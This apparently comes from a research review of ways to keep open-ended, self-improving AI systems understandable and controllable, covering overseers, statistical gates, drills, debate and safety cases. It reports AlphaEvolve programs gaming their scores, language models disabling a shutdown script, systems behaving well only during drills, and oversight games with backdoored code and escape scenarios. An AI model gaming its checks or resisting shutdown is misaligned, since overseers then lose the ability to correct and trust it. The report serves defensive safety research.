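When engineers can describe each design with a few numbers, they can limit the risk of testing new ones with a well-developed method called safe Bayesian optimisation. Yanan Sui and colleagues published an influential version in 2015. The method starts with at least one design known to be safe. For each untested design, it uses the results so far to calculate a range in which the true result very probably lies. It then tries only designs for which even the worst value in that range is acceptable.

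A simplified example with gliders shows how the safe region grows. Suppose that a glider is safe if it lands at 2 metres per second or slower, and that changing the tail angle by one degree changes the landing speed by at most 0.2 metres per second. If a glider with its tail at 10 degrees lands at 1.4, every angle from 10 to 13 degrees must be safe. The system tries 13 degrees and measures a landing speed of 1.5, which shows that angles up to 15.5 degrees are also safe. It can continue like this without testing a dangerous glider.

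Sui and colleagues tested their method on simulated problems, film recommendations and data from spinal cord stimulation therapy. Other researchers later used it to tune the controllers of small drones. These all tested safe exploration, but with only a few adjustable settings and a known measure of safety. An open-ended system may have many settings and no known measure of safety.

The designers must decide in advance what to measure, where the limit lies and how quickly results can change. If the figure of 0.2 is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. The guarantee also doesn't cover a glider with no tail. The method can greatly reduce novelty, because it can't cross a dangerous region to reach a safe one beyond it. If the best gliders have tails at 40 degrees and everything between 20 and 30 degrees is dangerous, the system will never find them.

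Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate both the novelty and the risk of artifacts that a few numbers can't describe. These estimates would apply more widely but wouldn't have the mathematical guarantee.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for the wider problem, which they call selective discovery. It uses MAP-Elites, a search method that divides the possible artifacts into niches by their characteristics. For gliders, the niches might be combinations of wingspan and weight. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) explains that each niche holds at most one artifact, the best found so far with those characteristics. The method repeatedly picks an artifact from an occupied niche, varies it and puts the offspring in the niche that matches its characteristics, if that niche is empty or holds a worse artifact.

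The proposed benchmark would give a system a list of wanted niches and a list of unwanted ones. The system would have to find very good artifacts for the first list without ever finding good ones for the second. The benchmark builds on a 2015 system that evolved pictures, with a niche for each kind of object that a neural network could recognise, so a picture of a harmless object could stand for a dangerous invention. A system might do well on the benchmark by learning which niches are related and avoiding parents that resemble the unwanted objects. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested a simpler version, in which a system looks for as many new ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

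Neither benchmark seems to have been published, though it would be easy to miss one under another name. Such a benchmark would be useful because it would directly measure how much safety restrictions reduce the system's wanted output. Researchers could run the system with and without the list of unwanted artifacts, then compare how many wanted niches it failed to fill. The loss might be large if the unwanted artifacts are stepping stones to the wanted ones.

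### Human selection and models of human interest

Designers who can't list the unwanted niches could let people choose as the system runs. Picbreeder's visitors made these choices at every step. Its designers had to decide how pictures vary and how many to show, but nobody had to define a good picture.

Picbreeder's unusually orderly networks are the best reason to think that human selection can help with understanding as well as control. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Woolley and Stanley combined human selection with an automatic search for novelty. Human input made the search more efficient, and Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether it also makes the products safer. How much novelty is lost through human selection depends on people's taste, because visitors may abandon a dull picture that would have led to interesting ones. Selection also takes time. Someone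 can compare fifteen pictures in a few seconds, but comparing fifteen 1,000-line programs could take days.

This is why researchers have tried to train or borrow models of what people would choose. In one approach, Li Ding and colleagues' quality diversity through human feedback, people judge which of two artifacts is more similar to a third. The system learns from their answers which differences people notice, then searches for good artifacts that differ in those ways. Designers don't have to define the niches themselves, which partly solves the problem of naming the dimensions of novelty in advance. Ding and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated robot arm, a maze and computer-generated images. In the robotics tests, a formula generated the answers instead of people, so those tests show that the method can learn from consistent answers but not how well it learns from real people.

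OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting. It chooses practice tasks for an AI agent in simulated worlds, including a simple game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. It favours tasks on which the agent is making progress, then uses the language model to pick out the interesting ones, given what the agent can already do. In a kitchen, for example, OMNI might reject moving a second identical plate once the agent has moved the first. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised random tasks or tasks chosen only because the agent was making progress on them. Hughes and colleagues see such results as early evidence that language models can guide exploration towards what people find new and interesting.

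An interesting artifact may still be dangerous or impossible to understand. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of interestingness may not match human values, and a system guided by them may produce artifacts that are new but uninformative or misleading. These models learned from what people wrote in the past, so they may also be worst at judging the most original artifacts.

Searching for outputs that a learned model scores highly can make the model's mistakes worse. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved pictures to get high scores from a neural network trained to recognise objects. Many looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the network was more than 99 per cent confident that they showed particular objects. The network was good at recognising ordinary photographs, but the search found pictures unlike any the network had been trained on. A model that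 predicts what people find interesting could fail in the same way. Designers could reduce this risk by regularly asking people how interesting they find a sample of the artifacts the model rates highest.

People can also steer a system by changing how it is scored between runs, which is how the mathematicians used AlphaEvolve. In one mathematician's problem, the score rose only when a construction was complete, so it didn't measure partial progress. The mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit, with a large penalty for anything missing. Users typically ran short experiments, studied the results and adjusted the setup after each one, and only later let one run for days.

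This worked well enough for several of the mathematicians to publish new results. It took patience, because the system often raised its score without doing anything useful. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians could recognise this partly because, as experts, they often knew roughly what answer to expect. Observers of a more open-ended system would have less knowledge to check its output against.

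### Fixed parts, records, stopping and going back

AlphaEvolve had no permission to change the scoring code, so its users could rely on the system not to rewrite it. Designers have to decide before the run which parts to protect this way, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers did with its tasks and archive rules.

Protecting the scoring code doesn't fully protect its measurements. One AlphaEvolve program returned a new type of list with its own definition of "length". The scoring code ran exactly as written, but it relied on the program under test for the list's length. A better design would have the scoring code convert every result into a simple format that the scoring code defines, and reject any result that doesn't fit.

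The protection also has to cover every way the scoring code can change. AlphaEvolve's search could not edit this code, but a separate AI assistant that helps people set up experiments could. One user complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the scoring code.

Fixed parts limit novelty because a system can't improve what it can't change. If the scorer misses a good kind of glider, the system will keep missing it until a person notices. This limit seems worth accepting for a few parts, such as the scorer, the records and the stop button.

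Records of descent are comparatively easy to keep. Pelleriti and colleagues stored every program in full, along with its parent, its score and the prompt that produced it. Their collection covers 10,672 distinct programs and 18,400 calls to language models. Sheth and colleagues worry that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce, and researchers can use these records to test directly how hard it is, at least for short runs on fixed problems.

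The researchers took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a run, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always worked but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76 per cent of the original's. Rollback therefore requires storing the artifacts themselves, because regenerating a deleted artifact from its instructions will probably produce something different and somewhat worse.

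People also need a way to find the version they want. The mathematicians created dozens of slightly different experiments and had trouble telling them apart. One asked for a tree of the modifications and a more efficient way to restore earlier versions. This user couldn't go back easily even though the records were complete, so designers should test rollback with the people who will use it.

Stopping a system is simple when it runs on a computer that people control and cannot act outside it. Users of AlphaEvolve could abandon an experiment whenever the system seemed to be exploiting the score. Stopping is harder with agents that might learn to avoid interruption. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, agents using some standard learning methods can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to resist it. Their proof covers agents that learn from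 rewards in a particular mathematical setting. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models working on maths problems had disabled a script that was about to shut them down. This finding supports placing the shutdown control where no agent can reach it.

Stopping the system or rolling it back loses little novelty if the archive keeps the abandoned branches for later study, but neither measure can undo what the system has already done elsewhere.

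### Written rules

Rules against some of those outside effects are easy to state. Sheth and colleagues suggest that open-ended systems should have rules or principles that stay the same while everything else changes, though they don't expect any list of them to cover every kind of harm.

Ordinary software can enforce a precise rule. For example, it can stop a system from sending anything to the internet by removing the connection. A broad rule, such as "do not help people hurt each other", needs a language model to interpret it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this second approach in 2022 and called it constitutional AI. A language model criticised its own answers against a list of written principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. They then trained it further on an AI model's judgements about which of two answers followed the principles better.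 The resulting assistant gave fewer harmful answers, according to human raters, while remaining helpful.

That test used conversations with a model that didn't modify itself afterwards. Systems that do change can lose a rule or follow it less, as the email agent and the coding agent did in the misevolution experiments. Separate software can protect a precise rule from such changes, but it can't as easily enforce a broad rule like "do not help people hurt each other".

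Novelty also creates gaps in precise rules. Suppose the designers forbid gliders with motors because they want every glider to come down soon after launch. The rule still allows a glider with a wound-up spring, because the designers forgot to mention springs. They could instead forbid flights longer than a minute, which would cover springs and anything else that keeps a glider in the air. Rules about effects generally cover new inventions better than rules about parts, provided somebody can measure the effect before the glider causes harm.

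The loss of novelty depends on how broad the rules are. A ban on internet access excludes little in a program that designs gliders, but a ban on anything a language model rates as risky might exclude many harmless designs, especially strange ones. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in an open-ended system.

### Overseers in layers

A language model that interprets rules is one kind of automated overseer. Sheth and colleagues propose arranging several overseers in layers. The first uses little compute and checks everything, passing doubtful cases to a more capable overseer or a person.

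Suppose a system makes 10,000 artifacts a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous artifacts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day, people have to examine about 109 artifacts, of which 9 are dangerous, and one dangerous artifact gets through. A second monitor could catch most of those the first one misses if it made different mistakes, but two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same artifact. The 100 false alarms also reduce novelty, because a monitor is more likely to flag artifacts unlike those it has seen before.

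AlphaEvolve is a modest real example. Before an experiment begins, an AI critic checks the setup for known ways a program might cheat. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critic was good at finding common problems, but new kinds of cheating still often appeared during the search. This is to be expected, since the critic's designers had written down the tricks they already knew.

William Saunders and colleagues tested a learned overseer more directly in 2018. The researchers defined what counted as a disaster in each of several Atari games. A person then watched an AI agent play for about four hours and blocked any action that would cause one. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the person's decisions, and this overseer replaced the person. When the disasters were simple to recognise, it prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. In a harder case it reduced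 their number but didn't eliminate them, because the agent found situations in which the overseer made mistakes. The researchers estimated that more complicated environments would need an impractical amount of human labour.

The Atari overseer stayed the same while the agent kept learning. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that develop alongside the system and might even be open-ended themselves. This would help an overseer recognise new kinds of artifact, but people would then have to oversee the overseer, and keep studying it if it were truly open-ended. As the two models change together, the overseer might also gradually come to accept whatever the system tends to produce. A third model added to monitor the overseer would need oversight too.

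The objection is strong if a changing overseer makes the final decision, but weaker if it can only add restrictions. Designers could keep a simple overseer that never changes, and let a learning overseer reject more artifacts but never approve one that the simple overseer has rejected. A bad update to the learning overseer then can't make the system less restricted than it would be with the simple one alone. People may have to review more false alarms, and the simple overseer will still miss new dangers. The designers would have to choose the simple overseer before the run, along with a way to replace it that only people can use.

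### Explaining an artifact before building on it

Overseers can keep dangerous artifacts out of the archive without anyone learning how the remaining ones work. Hughes and colleagues suggest preferring systems that are easy to explain, or whose purpose includes teaching the people who watch them. Designers could make this a strict requirement by allowing no artifact to become a parent until people understand it.

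For the glider program, two engineers might have to predict a new glider's stalling speed from the explanation alone. The designers would have to decide beforehand who these engineers are, what they must predict and what happens to gliders that fail the test. The test should check the engineers' predictions and not just ask whether they find the explanation convincing, since training for human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. Training a system to write solutions that are easy to check might help it pass.

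No experiment seems to have tested this requirement on an open-ended system. FunSearch comes closest, because the researchers worked out the symmetry in one program and used it to direct the next search. They did this because it was useful, not because the system required it. AlphaEvolve gives users short AI-written summaries of its programs. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the summaries as vague, but the summaries helped people decide which programs to examine more closely. Users wanted to know whether a good result came from a new strategy or a lucky configuration, but sometimes couldn't tell.

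The strict version would slow the system to the speed at which people can understand artifacts, and would exclude any stepping stone whose value or workings nobody can explain yet. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, most of the effort to understand artifacts would also have been wasted, because most programs were dead ends. Each run had 100 rounds, but the chain of parents from the best program back to the first was typically only six steps long on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks.

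A looser rule would therefore save a lot of work. The system could build on unexplained artifacts inside a sealed simulator, but nobody could use an artifact outside until people understood it and each of its ancestors. They might need to explain about six programs where the strict rule requires a hundred, though longer runs would presumably have longer chains of ancestors. For each program, the records would also have to include any others the language model saw when writing it, since ideas can come from those too. The looser rule seems the better choice for systems that designers can seal off, and it preserves most of the novelty. It offers no protection during the run if the seal fails.

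### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure is mainly good for and the strongest evidence that it works.

| Measure | Understanding or control? | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readable output | Understanding | Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a symmetry by reading a program and used it to improve a mathematical result |
| Limits on size and change | Both | Indirect: Pelleriti and colleagues recorded which edits help, but nobody compared different limits |
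| Staying near known safe behaviour | Control | Safe tuning of drones and other systems with a few adjustable settings; apparently no published test of selective discovery |
| Human selection and models of human interest | Control, and perhaps understanding | Orderly networks from Picbreeder; better training in simulated worlds with OMNI |
| Fixed parts, records, stopping and rollback | Control; records also help understanding | Mathematicians repeatedly stopped, adjusted and restarted AlphaEvolve, as Bäuerle and colleagues describe; replays showed that rollback needs stored artifacts |
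| Written rules | Control | Fewer harmful answers from a chat model that didn't modify itself |
| Layered or changing overseers | Control | A learned overseer prevented simple disasters in Atari games but not all complicated ones; no comparable test of changing overseers |
| Explanation before reuse | Both | No direct test; FunSearch's researchers improved a search by first understanding an earlier result |

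## Checking that control lasts as the system changes

A design measure that works when a system starts can fail after the system has changed many times. Suppose engineers test the glider program's stop button before they switch the program on. If the program can rewrite parts of itself, any later change could break the button, and the engineers' test did not cover those changes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for how such risks add up. If people permanently lose control with probability p at each risky step, and one step happens every τ days, the probability that they still have control after t days is

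P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

The formula was meant for rounds of oversight, but it also works for accepted changes. If one change in a thousand breaks the stop button and the system accepts ten a day, the chance that the button still works drops to one half after 693 changes, or about 69 days. A repeated check that catches nine out of ten of these harmful changes would extend this to nearly two years. The formula assumes that every accepted change is equally likely to break the button, which is optimistic for an open-ended system because later changes may be of kinds that the check wasn't designed to catch.

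Sheth and colleagues therefore call for continuous safety evaluation. They want benchmarks whose tasks and criteria change with the system, and they want testers to try to provoke failures in the whole running process instead of one frozen model. This leaves open how much evidence people should demand before they accept a change.

### Why a higher score isn't enough

The simplest gate, which researchers call a greedy gate, keeps a new version whenever it scores higher than the current one. Suppose the current agent can solve 60 per cent of all the tasks it might face and a new version can solve only 58 per cent. If each attempts its own random selection of 50 tasks, the worse agent will get the higher score about 38 per cent of the time. If the system proposes ten changes in a row, each two points worse than the agent it would replace, the gate will accept about four, and the agent's real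 ability will fall by about eight points even though each accepted version scored higher than the one it replaced.

Reusing the same test makes the problem worse. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, explain that a system can fit itself to the test tasks if it uses feedback from earlier tests to build later versions. For example, if a test had 200 tasks and an agent stored the answers to 6 that it used to get wrong, its score would rise by three percentage points even though it had learned nothing of general use.

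Better statistical methods can deal with luck and reused data, but they can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues proved that a bounded score can rise in every round while the true score falls.

### Limiting the chance of any bad change

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's formal proofs with statistical tests. The designers first choose δ, the highest probability they will tolerate that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement. Each change then goes through five steps:

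1. The system proposes changes and may use ordinary test data to pick a promising one.
2. It freezes that candidate.
3. It sets aside part of the error budget δ before seeing any new results.
4. The candidate and the current version attempt the same fresh tasks. The system adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the amount it set aside.
5. It records that amount as spent, even if the candidate failed.

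One way to divide the budget is to give the k-th test α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. If δ is 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the third about 0.0042. Their sum never exceeds 0.05, so the chance of any false acceptance stays below 5 per cent however many tests follow.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a program for numerical integration (estimating the area under a curve), for which they could calculate the true effect of every change. A gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate made no such mistakes, and its final programs solved an average of 77.7 per cent of their tasks, compared with 75.8 per cent for the quick gate, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A third gate, which tested each change carefully but had no lifetime budget, also made no mistakes.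 Its final programs did just as well, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical gate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for careful testing than for a lifetime budget.

A strict budget also makes the system miss improvements. In another of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test had a 29 per cent chance of detecting a certain modest improvement when the level allowed for that test alone was 0.05. At the level allowed for the tenth test, the chance was below 5 per cent.

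They also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, though for only two proposed changes. The gate accepted the first, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. It rejected the second, whose small apparent gain disappeared in the fresh test. One short run can't show how the gate would perform over hundreds of changes.

An open-ended system would have the most trouble in the long run. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any single test is capped, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite. For instance, if no test could favour a change by more than 1,000 to 1 and δ is 0.05, the system would accept at most 50 changes on average, even if it ran forever. Designers could avoid this by collecting more evidence for each later change, but checking would then take more and more resources. If they instead start a new budget,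 they lose the lifetime guarantee.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues set a looser goal. Their gate, TRUST, allows some mistakes but limits the share of bad changes among those it accepts. A change is bad in this sense if it lowers the true score by at least ε. They call the expected share the false evolution rate:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of accepted changes and F is the number of those that are bad. Under their assumptions, TRUST keeps this rate at or below a budget q.

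TRUST measures evidence as the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, task by task, that the new version isn't unacceptably worse than the current one. If the new version is unacceptably worse, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100. A gate that tests at level α therefore requires the money to reach 1/α units.

The level for round t out of T rounds is

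α_t = ρ_t × B_t × (R + 1),

where B_t is the remaining budget, R is the number of changes accepted so far, and ρ_t is the fraction of the budget that the gate may spend. By default ρ_t is 1/(T − t + 1), which divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. A language model may raise this fraction for a promising change or lower it for a risky one, but only before the test. The gate then deducts α_t/(R + 1) from the budget.

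Here is how the rule begins with q = 0.1 and ten rounds, if the language model makes no adjustment and the rule's upper and lower limits don't come into play:

| Round | What has happened | Remaining budget | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tests yet | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | Accepted the first change | 0.09 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | Rejected the first change | 0.09 | 0.01 | 100 |

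Each round uses up 0.01, whatever the result. Accepting a change lowers the standard for the next one, because one bad change out of two accepted is a smaller share than one out of one. If the gate accepts the first five changes, the sixth needs evidence of only about 17.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that revised their own prompts, memory and working methods for 30 rounds, without retraining the language model underneath. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The tasks came from HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles), DROP (reading questions that often need arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). This table averages the results over the six combinations of model and task set:

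| Gate | Gain in final score (points) | Accepted changes that didn't improve the score | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE, which limits mistakes within one round | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST had the highest average gain and accepted few useless changes. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no useless changes, but they accepted only three changes in total across all the runs, so this is weak evidence that they reliably reject useless ones.

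The reduction from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent is impressive, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker. With q set to 0.30 and ε to 0.10, Gao and colleagues could guarantee only that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of accepted changes in these runs would lower the score by ten points or more. The 2.78 per cent was the measured result, under a stricter standard that counts every accepted change that failed to improve the score. TRUST's final gain was only about one point higher than the greedy gate's. Its main advantage was stability, since agents under the greedy gate lost about five points on average in their worst decline, while agents under TRUST lost almost nothing.

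The tolerance ε could allow a slow decline. If it is ten points, a change that lowers the score by five points doesn't count as bad, but ten such changes in a row would lower it by fifty. Wu and colleagues report that Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in medical software in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Designers could guard against it by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

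For changes that could affect stopping or rollback, the stricter limit on making any mistake at all seems better than a limit on the share of mistakes, even if it slows the system down. If a system accepts a hundred changes and one disables the stop button, only 1 per cent of the changes were bad, but people can no longer stop the system.

Both gates certify an average score on tasks from a fixed source, so neither would detect that an agent had become harder to stop while getting better at answering questions. An open-ended system may also take on tasks that the source doesn't cover. If the glider program starts to design boats, its record in the flight simulator is little help in judging them. Wu and colleagues say that a new evaluation target needs a new argument, and that dividing the run into periods with separate budgets isn't enough on its own. Their guarantee also requires that the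 system can't rewrite the test, the data or the budget record.

### Scoring control itself

The mathematics works for any score between 0 and 1, not just one that measures task performance, so designers could test how well people control each version and use that as the score.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* is a useful starting point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes oversight as both understanding a process and exercising control over it, and defines the oversight gap as the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. A company may have enough experts and monitoring tools and still neglect to use them. A score for controllability should therefore record what people manage to do in practice. For the glider program, it might come from three kinds of drill:

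| Drill | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | An operator presses the button at a random moment | Every process halts within ten seconds and none restarts |
| Reversing | An operator restores last week's version | It behaves as it did last week, and nothing from the newer version is still running |
| Predicting | Two named engineers predict a new glider's stalling speed before the test | They are within 10 per cent |

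Designers should report these results separately. A system that people can always stop but never predict would have the same average as one they can stop half the time and predict half the time, although the two systems need very different fixes.

The number of drills also matters, because rare failures are easy to miss. If a system ignores the stop button one time in twenty, it takes about 60 drills to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate of one in a hundred it takes about 300 drills, and for one in a thousand about 3,000. A computer could run 300 stopping drills overnight. But if the system accepts ten changes a day, testing prediction 300 times after each change would require 3,000 predictions a day. Two engineers can't make that many, so they would have to test prediction on a sample of versions or during planned pauses.

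A control score also needs a different gate. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepts only improvements, and a system that already stops every time can't improve on that score, so the gate would reject every change. TRUST tests whether a new version is worse by more than a set amount, which suits control better if the amount is very small. Designers could combine this test with the strict lifetime limit on mistakes. Each change would then have to improve the task score and leave people about as able to stop, reverse and predict the system as they were with the original version. No standard control score seems to exist yet for open-ended systems.

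*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, also calls for measuring the results of override drills and the quality of approval decisions, because oversight can otherwise fail without anyone noticing. One of its formulas is less helpful. It requires

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O),

where H(A) is the variety in the agent's behaviour, H(O) is the variety in the overseer's responses, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agent that remains once we know the overseer's response. By a basic result in information theory, this is true of every overseer, including one who is asleep. A useful requirement would instead set a maximum for the remaining uncertainty, H(A | O).

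Drills must also closely resemble ordinary operation, or the system may come to behave well only during drills, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

### Judges that are weaker than the system

Drills can show whether a system stops when someone presses the stop button, but someone still has to decide when to press it. That decision gets harder if the system becomes more capable than the people or models that judge it.

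Engels and colleagues measured the problem with games between language models, in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability, another for its skill as an overseer and a third for its skill as an opponent. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general ability were 400 points above the overseer's:

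| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best, but at this gap the judge picks the correct side about as often as a coin toss would, so the judge's decision is almost useless.

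These estimates already include help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage against equally capable opponents, that general ability helps both sides equally, and that the target system is 800 points ahead. Oversight in a single step succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the chain succeeds only 27 per cent of the time, because every step has to succeed. When overseers have no such advantage, adding steps doesn't help.

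Oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap grew, but the pattern depended on the game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster with capability than overseers did, mainly because more of their backdoors were functional. Designers should therefore look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system.

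The games are simple, and the models behaved deceptively only because the researchers told them to, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Still, a system that improves itself can widen the gap without anyone deciding it should. Its designers would need to measure it again after every large improvement, and upgrade the overseer or pause the system if the gap had grown too wide.

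Later studies show that debate can help, though not reliably. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about science and technology. About half the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, still only somewhat better than guessing. Questioning a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, didn't help. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3 per cent.

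Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence for this is very weak, because the rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent could easily have been due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall may also have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model answered a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The share of wrong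 answers that the judge approved fell by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and they suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. People would have to repeat that test as the system changes, because a critic that can find the faults in current artifacts may miss those in later ones.

The best format also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism provided most of the benefit and that further replies added nothing measurable. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that replies can help when a model is trained on a weak judge's decisions. Letting the model answer its critic made up for most of the judge's weakness. Without a critic, the model learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. In *Collaborative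 Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers settled their disagreements step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol meant to give firmer guarantees when overseeing agents in use. It is based on conformal methods, which use past errors to set the level of caution. These methods usually need future cases to resemble past ones, so continuing novelty is a problem for them too.

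### Safety cases that expire

Gates, drills and judges each provide a different kind of evidence. A safety case combines such evidence in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms.

A safety case for the glider program might claim that no dangerous glider can leave the simulator. That claim could depend on the program having no internet connection, the program being unable to edit the acceptance gate, and an engineer approving every glider before anyone builds it. If someone later connects the program to a factory, the argument no longer holds, even if its wording hasn't changed.

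A safety case should therefore list the conditions that would make each claim expire. The claim about the acceptance gate might expire whenever the system gets a new tool, and the claim about engineers whenever they have to review more than six gliders a day. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed similar "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims to measurements so that people can see when part of the argument needs revision.

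In oversight research, Elasky and colleagues discuss a safety case that Buhl and others sketched in 2025, in which debate during training helps to make an AI system honest. The safety case assumes, among other things, that debate provides a reliable signal. That assumption becomes doubtful if the critic is no longer better than the judge at finding wrong answers, so developers could measure the gap between them every week and suspend the safety case when it gets too small.

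In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as for release. This is sensible because a system that acts during training can do harm before any release review. A claim in a safety case should expire when measurements show a change like the sharp rise in unapproved communication that OpenAI later found in its training records. How much safety cases for training would achieve depends on whether somebody has the authority to stop training when the safety argument fails, and whether that person works for the company that wants to continue.

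Keeping a safety case current also takes time. If an open-ended system invalidates three of the case's claims a day and its overseers can repair only two, they will have a backlog of unrepaired claims as well as a backlog of artifacts. They would have to pause the system until they caught up.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have tried to avoid a new review for every change by approving some changes beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022, and it published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. Under this guidance, a plan has three parts:

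- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each change must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new hospitals if the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed test. The company could then release that version without asking the FDA again, but it couldn't use the plan to make the software diagnose cancer.

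This is a good model for changes that people can describe in advance. The manufacturer has to choose the tests before it sees the results, and the regulator doesn't have to review every version. But under the guidance, changes should be specific and the manufacturer should be able to test them, whereas an open-ended system is useful partly because it makes changes that nobody specified.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment and technical documents don't count as substantial.

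The Act also requires systems to be designed for human oversight. *The CASE Framework* summarises Article 14 as requiring people who can interpret the system, intervene and override it. The article's measures include a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A bad artifact in an archive can similarly affect everything the system later builds from it, though the rule mentions only bias.

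These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a company could run an open-ended system in its laboratory for years without these duties applying, as long as it didn't test the system in real-world conditions.

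### Changes that nobody can describe

A plan can set limits that apply to every change, including changes nobody has imagined. Examples are a maximum weight for gliders and a ban on internet access. A statistical gate could check the gliders' performance, and regular drills could check that people can still stop the program.

Like a proof, the plan would still miss a danger that the people who wrote it hadn't considered, such as the poisonous coating. A new kind of change may also pass every listed test without anyone realising that the tests don't suit it. Judges might notice something odd, but the evidence on weaker judges gives little reason to rely on them when the system is much more capable than they are.

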